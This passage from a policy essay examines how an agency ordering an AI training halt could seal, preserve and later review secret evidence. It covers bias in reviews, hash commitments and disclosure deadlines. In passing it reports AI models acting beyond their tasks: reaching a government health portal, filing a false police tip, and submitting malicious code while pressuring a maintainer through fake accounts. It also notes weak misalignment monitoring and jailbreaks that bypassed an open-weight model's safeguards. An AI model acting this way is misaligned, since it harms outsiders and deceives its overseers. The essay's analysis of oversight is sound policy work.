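The government therefore waited 84 days for notice, and the public waited about two weeks longer. For roughly two-thirds of the 84 days, OpenAI did not know what its model had done. It then took almost four weeks to send the email because it wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account. OpenAI has since accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The messages behind Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also show that the government had its own delays after the email arrived.

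Unlike the public in the cryptography case, Australia could examine its own computers. OpenAI said the model had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Albanese added that it had written files to an internal server, which was still under forensic investigation when Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) compared the two accounts. Both sides agreed that there was no evidence of access to patients' records. A developer's report is easier to trust when the people affected can compare it with their own records. A halt agency could make a similar comparison if it kept its own logs of a test instead of depending on the developer's.

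Anthropic took about as long to report a smaller incident. In July one of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, where it ended up marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". That delay would mean Anthropic notified them in about September. On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a broader account of Claude taking unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

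In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was testing another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted. It published its findings in October, about three months later, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Anthropic published an assessment the same month and called the model's conduct a severe form of dishonesty.

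Of the three cases, the British one most resembles an international agency testing models before a halt. The institute had run the test with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. An agency looking for dangerous capabilities might reasonably do the same, since safeguards can hide them. But if one of its tests harmed an outsider, the agency would have to report its own mistake, and the evidence for the halt might come from the same test. The agency would then be tempted to keep the whole file secret to protect its reputation.

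The institute used some of the time well. It replayed the scenario and found that telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. When asked separately, the model often answered that attacking would be harmful. The institute could not have learned this on the first day. But a developer or tester can immediately send a short warning to the people affected and publish the analysis later. OpenAI's experience in Australia suggests that waiting for a complete account mostly delays the warning, which others need soonest.

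These delays matter for a halt because an agency can only act on evidence it has. If a developer fails to notice an alarming action for two months, its report will be late even if it has a duty to report everything immediately. The agency would need to be able to monitor the models itself, or to require developers to search their records often. A reviewer would also have to distinguish between when an event happened, when someone noticed it, and when the agency heard about it. Otherwise, the reviewer might blame the agency for a developer's delay, or a developer for the agency's.

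### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outsiders have also begun to judge secret AI evidence on the public's behalf. Anthropic had argued in a risk report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) was low. The evaluation group METR reviewed this argument with access to examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and published its conclusions on 20 October in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

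METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The withheld examples made METR think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

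METR explained why it agreed with Anthropic, so readers could see that the reassurance might not hold as models became more capable, which has been happening quickly. If it had announced only its agreement, readers might have assumed that the safeguards worked. METR also disclosed that the secret examples had lowered its opinion of the monitoring. Readers who had formed too favorable a view from Anthropic's public report could therefore correct it without seeing anything secret. Charnock and colleagues wanted evaluators to disclose whether redactions were material to their conclusions, and METR's review shows that an evaluator can do roughly this in practice.

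It also has limits. Readers still do not know what the examples were or how much weaker they made the monitoring look. Another expert might have found the same material less worrying, or more so. Like the Kennedy review board, an evaluator who sees some withheld material may not see everything relevant.

A report like METR's could also work for a halt, although the reviewers would be checking a claim that something was dangerous rather than safe. They might write that they agreed with the halt, that the secret test was less convincing than the agency's summary implied, and that an intercept they couldn't describe had persuaded them. A developer that had lost months of training would want more than this, but it would at least know which part of the case to challenge. The agency would also have a reason to write an honest summary, because the reviewers would compare it with the file.

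### Disclosure without a deadline

METR could publish its view of withheld evidence about three months after the date of the risk assessment. The public has no comparable timetable for the cryptographic discoveries. Prince wrote that Cloudflare could not give all the details "yet", which implies that more will follow but doesn't commit anyone to providing it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets America's civilian cryptography standards, announced on 3 December that a more aggressive timetable for retiring vulnerable algorithms would come soon. That timetable will help organisations plan their upgrades, but it need not explain the secret discoveries.

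The joint statement does not promise fuller disclosure, so nobody can accuse the companies of breaking a promise. They may have had good reasons to avoid a date, since they can't know how quickly the rest of the world will replace its cryptography. But they could have promised to publish the dates of discovery, or explain why they could not, after a specific event such as the end of their own migration in 2027. OpenAI's plan for Australia depended on the end of its investigation, but OpenAI controlled when that came. An outside event, or a fixed date for at least a progress report, would have been harder to postpone.

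The companies may not get to choose when the details come out. They acknowledge that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research, and two of them found weaknesses separately within a few months. A laboratory elsewhere could make the same discovery and publish it, or a government could find it and keep it secret. A mathematical weakness is harder to keep secret than an intercept, because anyone with a capable enough model could find it independently, and such models are becoming more common.

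## Can a later review establish whether a halt was justified?

A reviewer who receives everything withheld from the public, including the methods and dates, still has to decide what to judge. In the invented case, the evidence was an intercept about a second developer and the transcript of a test in which a model broke into grid-control software. The first question is whether this evidence was authentic, meaning that the transcript came from the model the agency named, the intercept came from the channel the intelligence service described, and nobody altered either. The second is whether the evidence supported the agency's finding on the day of the order. The third is whether the danger was real, meaning that one of these models would have done serious damage without the halt.

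A review can reach different answers on whether the records were authentic, whether the danger was real, and whether officials had sound reasons for the halt. The German reports on Curveball, the defector who made up a story about Iraqi weapons trucks, were authentic records of false claims. An agency deceived by an equally convincing source might have sound reasons for a halt even though there was no danger. An agency could also act on a forged intercept and be right about the danger by luck. A company that lost six months to a halt will mostly want to know whether the danger was real, but reviewers will make large mistakes if they judge the officials by that standard.

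### Why a justified halt can be a false alarm

Suppose a halt causes 1 unit of harm and prevents 50 units if the danger is real. If the chance of danger is p, the halt prevents 50p units of harm on average, so it prevents more harm than it causes whenever 50p is greater than 1, or p is greater than 2%.

| Chance that the danger is real | Average harm prevented | Cost of the halt | Share of such halts with no real danger |
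|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 1 | 99% |
| 2% | 1 | 1 | 98% |
| 10% | 5 | 1 | 90% |
| 50% | 25 | 1 | 50% |

If the model has a 10% chance of causing harm, the halt is clearly justified, since it prevents five times as much harm as it causes. On average, ten such halts would cause 10 units of harm and prevent 50, but nine of the ten halted models would never have hurt anyone. A reviewer who counted those nine halts as errors would condemn a policy that prevented 40 more units of harm than it caused.

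The agency's track record would be of limited help to reviewers. If each halt had a 10% chance of being necessary, as the agency estimated, there would still be a 35% chance that ten halts in a row were all unnecessary. That chance falls below 5% only after 29 unnecessary halts in a row, and an agency is unlikely to survive that many. Reviewers therefore have to judge each halt on the evidence in its file.

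This arithmetic is easy to abuse. An agency that put the harm at 5,000 units could defend a halt at a chance of 0.02%, and almost any alarming test result might seem to reach that. The break-even chance also rises if the halt only partly works. If it prevents half the harm, for example, the break-even chance doubles from 2% to 4%. A two-week pause for more tests might have achieved nearly as much at a fraction of the cost. The agency should record its estimates of cost, harm and probability when it orders the halt, because once it faces criticism it could easily find estimates that better support its decision.

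A successful halt may also remove the evidence of what it prevented. During the six months, grid operators repair the flaws, the developer adds safeguards, and no attack happens, but none would have happened if the model had been harmless either. Suppose the chance of real danger was 10% and a halt prevents an attack in nine out of ten cases where the danger is real. A year without an attack should then lower a reviewer's estimate only from 10% to about 9%. A country outside the treaty could supply better evidence if one of its developers trained a similar model without protection and nothing went wrong, although that would be a single case under different conditions.

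### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable the outcome was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the classic experiments. Students in Israel read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between British and Gurkha forces in Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some also read a sentence, usually false, saying which outcome had happened. In one group, students who read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that Britain had won gave it 57%. In all 24 comparisons of this kind, students thought an outcome more likely when it had been reported to them, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

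Fischhoff then told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. This barely helped, since the reported outcome still raised their estimates by an average of 9.2 points. Another 94 students tried to guess the answers of people who hadn't known the outcome, and it raised their guesses by 8.7 points.

The students also judged the importance of facts differently depending on who they believed had won. Those who believed that Britain had won gave more weight to the detail that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses." Reviewers of a halt could read a long test transcript in a similar way. They would see the most alarming lines as decisive after an attack on a real grid, but the evaluators' caveats as decisive after a quiet year.

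Attempts to repeat the experiment with the 80 students have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen et al., 2021) found the effect again with 890 participants. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda et al., 2025) found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and only a small effect when it pooled all its comparisons. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three attempts to replicate the 1975 study, two of which failed. Hindsight might therefore distort a review by much less than ten points, and nobody has measured the effect in experts who spend months on a secret file.

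The evidence is stronger for outcome bias, the tendency to rate a decision by how it turned out even when one knows the odds the decision-maker faced. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 American students short accounts of medical decisions. In one, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). They gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70.

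Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one ending. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. Only 44 said the outcome should probably or definitely not count, and even they rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96). The study used a single medical story, so the size of the effect may not carry over to AI. But it suggests that a reviewer can sincerely promise to ignore the outcome and still be influenced by it.

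After a halt, this bias would usually work against the agency, because nothing visible would happen after most justified halts. Political pressure could instead favor the agency, since the governments that voted for the halt would like to hear that it prevented harm.

Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome can be fair evidence about a decision when the person judging it doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to deceive. The public is in this position while the file is secret. A developer that lost six months and never saw any sign of danger has some reason to suspect a bad decision. Reviewers who can read the file have much less excuse for judging by the outcome.

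### Showing reviewers the file as it stood

To limit both biases, the agency could save an unaltered copy of the file on the day of the order. Reviewers would read this copy first and record a verdict, along with the probability that the danger was real, before seeing any later evidence. They would know that a halt had happened and that no grid had failed since. But they need not know whether the second developer had been a few weeks from success, or whether the intelligence service had since come to doubt its intercept. Secrecy helps because it is easier to keep reviewers from learning about later events that newspapers never reported.

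The review's staff could also mix in files from cases where the agency considered a halt but decided against it, and remove the decision from every file. If reviewers could not tell which files had led to a halt, the evidence for the halt was probably no stronger than evidence the agency had found too weak in other cases. This would only work if the agency kept good records of the halts it considered but did not order.

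Interviews are a poor substitute for written records. Fischhoff describes another study, in which students estimated the chances of various events during President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. Officials might honestly misremember their doubts at a council meeting in the same way. Each adviser and council member should therefore record a probability before the vote, and the file should include the estimates of those who disagreed.

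Reviewers might also be less swayed by the outcome if they read the agency's reasons for the halt before any account of what followed. Aiyer and colleagues cite 2016 work by Sezer and others, which found that drawing attention to decision-makers' intentions before people judged them reduced outcome bias.

One weakness of the frozen file is that it contains only what the agency chose to collect. The reviewers should judge officials by what they knew, as the reviewers of WHO's flu declaration did, but should also ask what the officials could easily have found out. After recording their first verdict, they need the later material as well. Chilcot, unlike Butler, knew that MI6 would withdraw much of its Iraq intelligence. The reviewers should also repeat the review for later dates in the halt, since evidence that justified stopping in January might not justify continuing the halt in April.

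### Running the test again

Evaluators can give a saved AI model the same test again, whereas they cannot repeat an intercepted phone call under controlled conditions. They need the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training that determine how it behaves), the test questions, the simulated grid, the prompts and software tools, and logs of the original runs. American and Chinese experts could then each repeat the test in a secure facility. A government that distrusted a halt, as Russia doubted the American-led findings on Iraq, could at least see the model's abilities for itself.

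Developers already reuse old tests to compare models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer model produced working attacks 181 times when the experiment was rerun. The test left out some of the browser's normal defences, so it did not show that every attack would have worked against an ordinary user. A reviewer of the invented halt would want to know about any similar simplifications in the simulated grid.

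A failed rerun can be weak evidence against the original finding. Carlini and colleagues ran the newer model about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and only one run found the most serious flaw. If the true success rate was one in a thousand, a reviewer would miss the flaw about nine times in ten with a hundred new runs, and more than a third of the time with a thousand. Reviewers should therefore know how many attempts the agency made before it reported a success, and make at least as many themselves.

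Small changes in software can also spoil a test. Carlini and colleagues warn that some of the model's attacks on Linux would probably stop working if someone rebuilt the same system with different settings. A reviewer who used a newer version of the grid software might wrongly conclude that the agency had exaggerated. The agency would have to preserve the model and the whole test environment, perhaps including old hardware.

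Prompting methods also improve, so five years later evaluators might get a halted model to do things that nobody could get it to do at the time. This would be good evidence that the danger was real, but it could not show that the agency had adequate grounds for the halt. Reviewers could run the test with the original prompts and tools to check the agency's result, then repeat it with the best current methods to see what the model can do. If they could not reproduce the original result even with the best methods and enough attempts, they would have good reason to suspect a mistake or a forgery.

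Reviewers should also check whether the model discovered the attack or reproduced it from its training data. When Carlini and colleagues asked the newer model to exploit some known Linux flaws, it sometimes referred to published instructions. Using a previously unknown flaw avoids this problem, but somebody has to verify that the flaw was unknown. VulnCheck, a security company, noticed that Anthropic's public records included several flaws that seemed to have been fixed before Anthropic reported them to the software's maintainers. The maintainers may have found those flaws independently. Reviewers of a halt could compare the date of any public fix with the dates of the model's training data.

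Preserving the halted model is a serious security risk because its weights may be the most dangerous item in the file. Someone who stole them could use the model to attack other targets, whereas a stolen intercept would reveal only one secret. But if the agency deleted the weights for safety, it would destroy the best evidence for or against its decision.

### Sealing the file with a published code

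Before rerunning anything, reviewers need to know that the agency has not changed the file since the halt. A cryptographic commitment, the short code introduced earlier, can show this without making the file public.

On the day of the order, the agency puts the evidence into one digital file, F, with a list of its contents. A computer generates a long random number, r, of say 256 binary digits, and adds it to the file as padding. The agency runs the padded file through a hash function, H, which is a public procedure that turns any file into a short code of fixed length. The hash function SHA3-512 produces a code of 128 characters. The agency publishes the code, c = H(r, F), and keeps F and r secret.

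Years later, the agency gives reviewers F and r, and they compute the code themselves. If even one comma in the file has changed, the code will be completely different. A good hash function makes it practically impossible to recover the file from the code or to find a second file that produces the same code.

The padding prevents outsiders from guessing a document's contents. If the agency committed only to the halted company's name, anyone could hash the names of a dozen leading developers and see which one matched. Adding 256 random digits makes this infeasible, because a guesser would have to guess the digits too. Padding matters less for a long transcript, since nobody could guess its exact wording, but a halt file would contain many short documents.

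The agency could also compute a code for each document separately and publish a single code computed from the list of those codes. It could later release the grid test and show that it belonged to the original file, while keeping the intercept sealed. Each document would need its own padding, or outsiders could guess the short ones from their codes.

The published code also needs a date that people other than the agency can confirm. A trusted timestamping service can sign the code together with the time it was received. The agency could also print the code in several newspapers, or send it to governments that distrust one another.

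Anthropic has used commitments in this way for dangerous software flaws. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues could describe few of the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found, because maintainers had fixed less than 1% of them. They published codes for some of the flaws and attacks they could not yet describe, and promised to replace each code with the document behind it within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. Readers could then confirm that the company had the evidence when it made its claims.

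Anthropic has since built a much larger public record of these codes, with 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Once the period for private repair ends, the company publishes the details of a flaw so that anyone can check them against the recorded code. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each sealed record includes the location of the flaw, a description, the steps to reproduce it and a second code for the program that demonstrates the attack. Anthropic can therefore open the record without publishing the attack program, and the same method would be very useful for hazardous evidence. The listed contents do not include random padding, but omitting it is probably safe for records with long technical descriptions.

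The ledger's dates are less convincing than its codes. The "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed the code or first listed it. To prove a date, an outsider would need an independently saved copy of the page. VulnCheck also noticed that Anthropic had not updated the ledger during its first three weeks.

The joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI on the weaknesses they found in internet cryptography does not mention a cryptographic commitment. If each company had published one, in the form of a code, on the day of its discovery, it could later have proved that it told the government promptly. The code would have kept the method secret in the meantime, and publishing a similar code every day, whether or not the company had found anything, would have kept the date secret too.

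### Commitments that must last for decades

Hash functions become less secure as researchers find better attacks. SHA-1 was once a standard choice, but in 2017 researchers produced two different documents with the same SHA-1 code. An agency with that ability could prepare two versions of a file before a halt, publish their shared code, and later reveal whichever version suited it. Claude has since found a further attack on SHA-1, according to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*. AI may also make newer hash functions insecure sooner.

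An agency that wanted to seal a file for thirty years would therefore have to renew the commitment. While the old hash function was still secure, the agency would combine the file with the old code and timestamp, compute a new code with a stronger function, and have the new code timestamped too. If it waited until someone had broken the old function, the new code would prove only that the file had existed on the day of renewal. The agency could also use two unrelated hash functions from the start, so that a forger would have to break both.

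Timestamps can fail even when the hash function is secure, because they usually depend on digital signatures. Many services sign with RSA or elliptic curves, the two families that outsiders suspected after the announcements of December 2026. Someone who could forge these signatures could give a new file an old date. Newer signature schemes are not necessarily safer. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Printed newspapers would still prove the date if every digital signature failed, as long as libraries kept copies.

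### What a matching code cannot prove

A matching code does not show that the file's contents are true. Carlini and colleagues point out that the files behind their codes could have been empty. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the findings from Anthropic's models and confirmed 6,009, or about 94%. A commitment would have worked equally well for the 367 they did not confirm. An agency could also commit to a forged intercept, and the code would prove only that the forgery existed by the time of the halt.

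The code also cannot show that the file is complete, since the agency could leave out the tests in which the model looked harmless. To make this harder, the testing system could number every run automatically and include the previous run's code in each new record, so that later removing an unwelcome result would break the chain. But evaluators could still run tests on another machine and not report them.

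The agency could commit to several files, such as one that supports the halt and one that casts doubt on it, and later open the more convenient one as though it were the only one. Anthropic reduces this problem by never removing a code from its ledger, so readers can count the unopened entries. However, if the company withdraws a finding before publication, the entry shows only its code and date, and readers may never learn what it contained. The company may have innocent reasons for a withdrawal, such as a duplicate or a corrected description. For a halt, a treaty could require a single numbered register of commitments and let reviewers open every entry, including withdrawn ones.

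### The CIA's interrogation tapes

A commitment is also useless if someone destroys the file. In 2002, CIA officers videotaped the interrogations of two terrorism suspects, Abu Zubaydah and Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri, at a secret prison in Thailand. The sessions included waterboarding. The CIA kept 92 tapes. In November 2005 Jose Rodriguez, the head of its clandestine service, had them destroyed, although government lawyers had advised against it.

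The public learned from the *New York Times* in December 2007 that the CIA had destroyed tapes of interrogations. The 9/11 Commission had asked the CIA for material about interrogations, but the agency had not told it that the tapes existed. The commission's two chairs later accused the CIA of obstructing their work. A federal prosecutor investigated the destruction for almost three years and brought no charges over it.

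Rodriguez said he wanted to protect the officers whose faces appeared on the tapes. This was a legitimate reason to keep the tapes secret, but the CIA could have protected the officers by sealing the tapes or blurring their faces. According to an internal CIA email released in 2010, Rodriguez also feared the reaction if the tapes became public.

The CIA's inspector general had watched the tapes in 2003, before they were destroyed. The review found that interrogators had used much more water than the Justice Department's legal approval described. It also found blank and broken tapes, and a gap of 21 hours that included two waterboarding sessions. Later investigators, including the Senate Intelligence Committee, learned a great deal from the CIA's written messages about the interrogations, but they could no longer compare those accounts with the recordings. Reviewers of a halt would be in a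 similar position if they had the agency's summary of the grid test but the logs were gone.

If the CIA had published a code for each tape in 2002, it could not have later denied that the tapes had existed, but the codes would not have restored the destroyed recordings. Custody rules for a halt file therefore need to prevent any single official or organisation from destroying the only copy. They should also require the agency to give reviewers an inventory unprompted, since the September 11 commission could not ask for tapes it did not know about. The officials who ordered the halt should have no say over when copies may be deleted.

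Leaving copies with several governments would protect the documents, but few people would want those governments to hold the weights of a model that can attack power grids. The agency could encrypt the weights, store copies in different countries and divide the key among five custodians so that any three together could unlock the weights. The weights would still be recoverable if two custodians lost or destroyed their parts of the key, and two dishonest custodians could not unlock them on their own. But the encryption would have to stay secure for as long as the evidence was sealed, and anyone who stole an encrypted copy could keep it until someone found a way to break the encryption.

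## When should the evidence be opened, and what should follow if it falls short?

The agency needs to open each document late enough to avoid harm, which depends on why the document is secret, and early enough for someone to do something about any mistake it reveals. Opening a file forty years later does little for a halted developer, even if the file is well preserved. Some documents can't be opened safely until it is too late to act on them, so only reviewers with security clearances can check that evidence in time.

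### How long each secret stays sensitive

Informants' names may have to stay sealed for life, while company secrets lose value with each new generation of models. The content of an intercept can often be released earlier than the method, for example once the channel is no longer used.

Hazardous methods stay dangerous until there is a defence against them, which could take three weeks or never happen. The rules for nuclear secrets and for software flaws deal with this uncertainty in opposite ways.

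In American law, Restricted Data means information about the design of nuclear weapons, the production of the nuclear material they use, and the use of that material to generate energy. Under the Atomic Energy Act, this information is secret from the moment someone creates it. It has no automatic release date, and the 25-year rule does not apply to it. The Energy Department can release it only after deciding that publication would not create an undue risk to national defence and security. The department must keep looking for information it can release, but if it fails to do so, the information stays secret.

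This caution makes sense for a bomb design, since nobody can issue a fix that protects a city from it. But without an end date, information can stay sealed after it has become public. In 1979 the US government obtained a court order to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had pieced it together largely from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information.

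Researchers who find a flaw in someone else's software usually tell its maker privately and publish the details after a deadline, commonly about 90 days. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for such flaws, tightened its policy on 13 November 2026. It now publishes each flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the maker has fixed it (Silvanovich 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). The period will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. The team still allows rare exceptions, as it did for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors.

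The deadline is useful because the software's maker can remove the danger but might otherwise be slow to act. No single company can remove the danger of a nuclear weapon design, so a deadline would put pressure on nobody. A halt file could contain both kinds of secret. The grid flaws in the invented case would suit a deadline. A general method for training models to find such flaws would be closer to Restricted Data, because operators cannot repair flaws that nobody has found yet. The recent cryptography findings fall in between, since a defence exists but may take years to install everywhere.

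### Why software deadlines are getting shorter

AI has made it less useful to keep a software flaw secret. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. The company is cutting its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, for flaws it reports from January 2027. It will negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update, including critical infrastructure, so a flaw in grid controls would probably qualify.

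Repairs of software flaws lag far behind discoveries. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to software maintainers and knew of 629 fixes, or about 12%. Many of the reports were recent, so that share should rise. But the company admitted in November that some serious flaws had passed its own 90-day deadline without being published, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days. Project Zero wanted a rule simple enough for software to apply, partly because it could no longer negotiate over every flaw. A halt agency with hundreds of sealed documents would have the same reason to prefer opening dates that take effect without a new decision.

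Opening part of a file can also reveal the rest. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (October 2026), Ament, Edelman and Barry described giving GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks for about $1,000 each. The agency should therefore wait until grid operators have installed a fix before it publishes anything about the flaw, including the name of the affected product.

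Security teams disagree about how much it helps to delay disclosure further once a fix is public. Silvanovich thinks the delay is now close to useless, because attackers can work out the details from the fix almost immediately. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* keeps a 30-day delay to give users time to install the fix. The delay seems worth keeping for a power grid, because few attackers may bother to study an obscure fix for industrial equipment, but many would read a report on why the world had stopped training AI.

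### How fast others catch up, and what a halt does to that

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a rough idea of how long a dangerous ability stays limited to a few developers. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared them with the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer. GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, did about as well at cyberattack tasks as closed models four to seven months older. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the research group Epoch AI put the gap for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, at six to seven months.

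Anthropic had tried to use this gap to protect people. In April it restricted Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete attacks on its own, to trusted defenders. In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 to everyone. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model had strong abilities of the same kind, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Defenders had used their few months to find more than 10,000 flaws, which still had to be fixed.

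The gap between open-weight models and the frontier varies with the test. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put one leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the frontier and another, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private figure may be more realistic because developers can tune a model to public tests. All these figures count from a model's release, whereas the model in the invented case was still in training. An agency might reasonably guess that outsiders would need six months to a year to match it.

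A halt would change this estimate, because it would stop the other developers' large training runs too. Suppose they would normally catch up in L months, the halt lasts H months, and they progress at a fraction s of their usual speed during it. If they have not caught up when the halt ends, they need L + (1 − s)H months in total. If they catch up during the halt, they need L/s months. The table assumes L = 6.

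| Speed of catching up during the halt | Time to catch up with a six-month halt | Time to catch up with a five-year halt |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 months | 6 months |
| 50% | 9 months | 1 year |
| 10% | 11.4 months | 5 years |
| 1% | 11.9 months | about 5.5 years |

The right speed is very uncertain. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level if a long-term agreement made such research illegal. Scher calls this estimate speculative, and effort may not translate directly into speed. A six-month halt on large training runs, by contrast, would leave researchers in their jobs with time to think. Scher also cites evidence that about half of the new methods behind two well-known models needed fewer than eight top AI chips to develop, too few for inspectors to detect. Developers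 might therefore come out of a halt with a stock of untried ideas and catch up faster than the table suggests.

A halt would lengthen how long a dangerous method stays rare. If there is no defence against the method, the agency, by ordering the halt, would also lengthen the time that the evidence is worth keeping secret. The effect is different for a flaw that people can repair. Suppose grid operators need nine months to install a fix. Without a halt, attackers might find the flaw after six months, when many grids were still exposed. With a six-month halt that slowed progress to 10% of normal speed, attackers would need more than eleven months, by which time the flaw would be fixed. In both cases the agency could safely publish after nine months, so the halt would make the grids safer without delaying the release of the evidence.

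This gives the agency a conflict of interest. It could argue that publication would be unusually harmful because the halt had kept the method rare, and then renew both the halt and the secrecy. Tying release to the progress of repairs would be safer, with a fixed date for an outside panel to review anything still sealed. Renewing the halt should not change that date.

### What can still be put right

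In the invented case, a finding that the evidence was weak could end the halt early only if it came within six months. The developer could still be compensated after that, as long as the company still exists and can show what it lost. A correction to the agency's testing methods is useful if it comes before the next halt.

Courts put time limits on reopening a decision, and secret evidence can easily come out too late to meet them. In 1993 Bosnia sued Yugoslavia for genocide at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states. Serbia later replaced Yugoslavia in the case. The minutes of the Supreme Defence Council, which commanded the Yugoslav army, might have shown how closely Belgrade directed the Bosnian Serb forces. Serbia had given the minutes to a separate UN war crimes tribunal, which agreed to keep sensitive passages from the public for national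 security reasons. People involved told the *New York Times* in 2007 that Serbia's real aim had been to keep those passages from the ICJ. Bosnia asked the ICJ to demand full copies, and the court declined.

In February 2007 the ICJ ruled that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica in 1995. It held that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide or punish those responsible, but cleared Serbia of committing it or being complicit in it. Much of the withheld material became public in 2011, during the war crimes tribunal's trial of a former Yugoslav army chief, and gave more detail on how Belgrade had supported the Bosnian Serb army. It is hard to say whether this would have changed the ruling, because the ICJ already knew of substantial support and wanted proof that Belgrade controlled the operations in which the killings took place.

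A state can ask the ICJ to revise a judgment if it discovers a decisive fact that neither it nor the court knew at the time, provided its ignorance was not due to negligence. It must apply within six months of the discovery and within ten years of the judgment. A lawyer for Bosnia applied on 23 February 2017, three days before the ten years ran out. The court took no action because Bosnia's three-member presidency had not jointly authorised the application, and by then the ten-year deadline had passed. Any argument based on the 2011 releases would also have had to overcome the six-month limit, which had expired years before.

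If the minutes had been under one of the UN's 30- or 60-year seals, the ten years would have run out before anyone outside could read them. A halt treaty could avoid this by counting the time for a claim from the day the relevant evidence opens. States would object, fairly, that they could then never treat an old halt as settled. To address this, the treaty could set a final date for ordinary claims but allow later ones if the agency had hidden evidence from its reviewers.

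Article 5.7 of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, the SPS Agreement, lets a country restrict imports provisionally when the scientific evidence is insufficient. The country must base the restriction on the information available, look for more, and review the restriction "within a reasonable period of time".

In 1999, Japan lost a case that the United States had brought under Article 5.7. To keep out the codling moth, an orchard pest, Japan required exporters to prove that their pest treatment worked on each variety of a fruit, even if they had already proved it for another. The WTO's Appellate Body held that the reasonable period depends on the case, including how hard the missing information is to get. It found that Japan could have obtained the information fairly easily and had taken too long, even though the duty had existed only since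 1995.

On that reasoning, an AI agency's deadline should be set in months, because evaluators can rerun a test on the halted model within weeks. The duty to look for more evidence would matter as much as the deadline, since an agency that has won its halt may not want to test the model again. But enforcing the deadline as Article 5.7 does would be too slow. A provisional trade measure doesn't lapse when the reasonable period ends. Another country has to bring a case and win it, which would take much longer than a six-month halt.

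### Paying for a mistake

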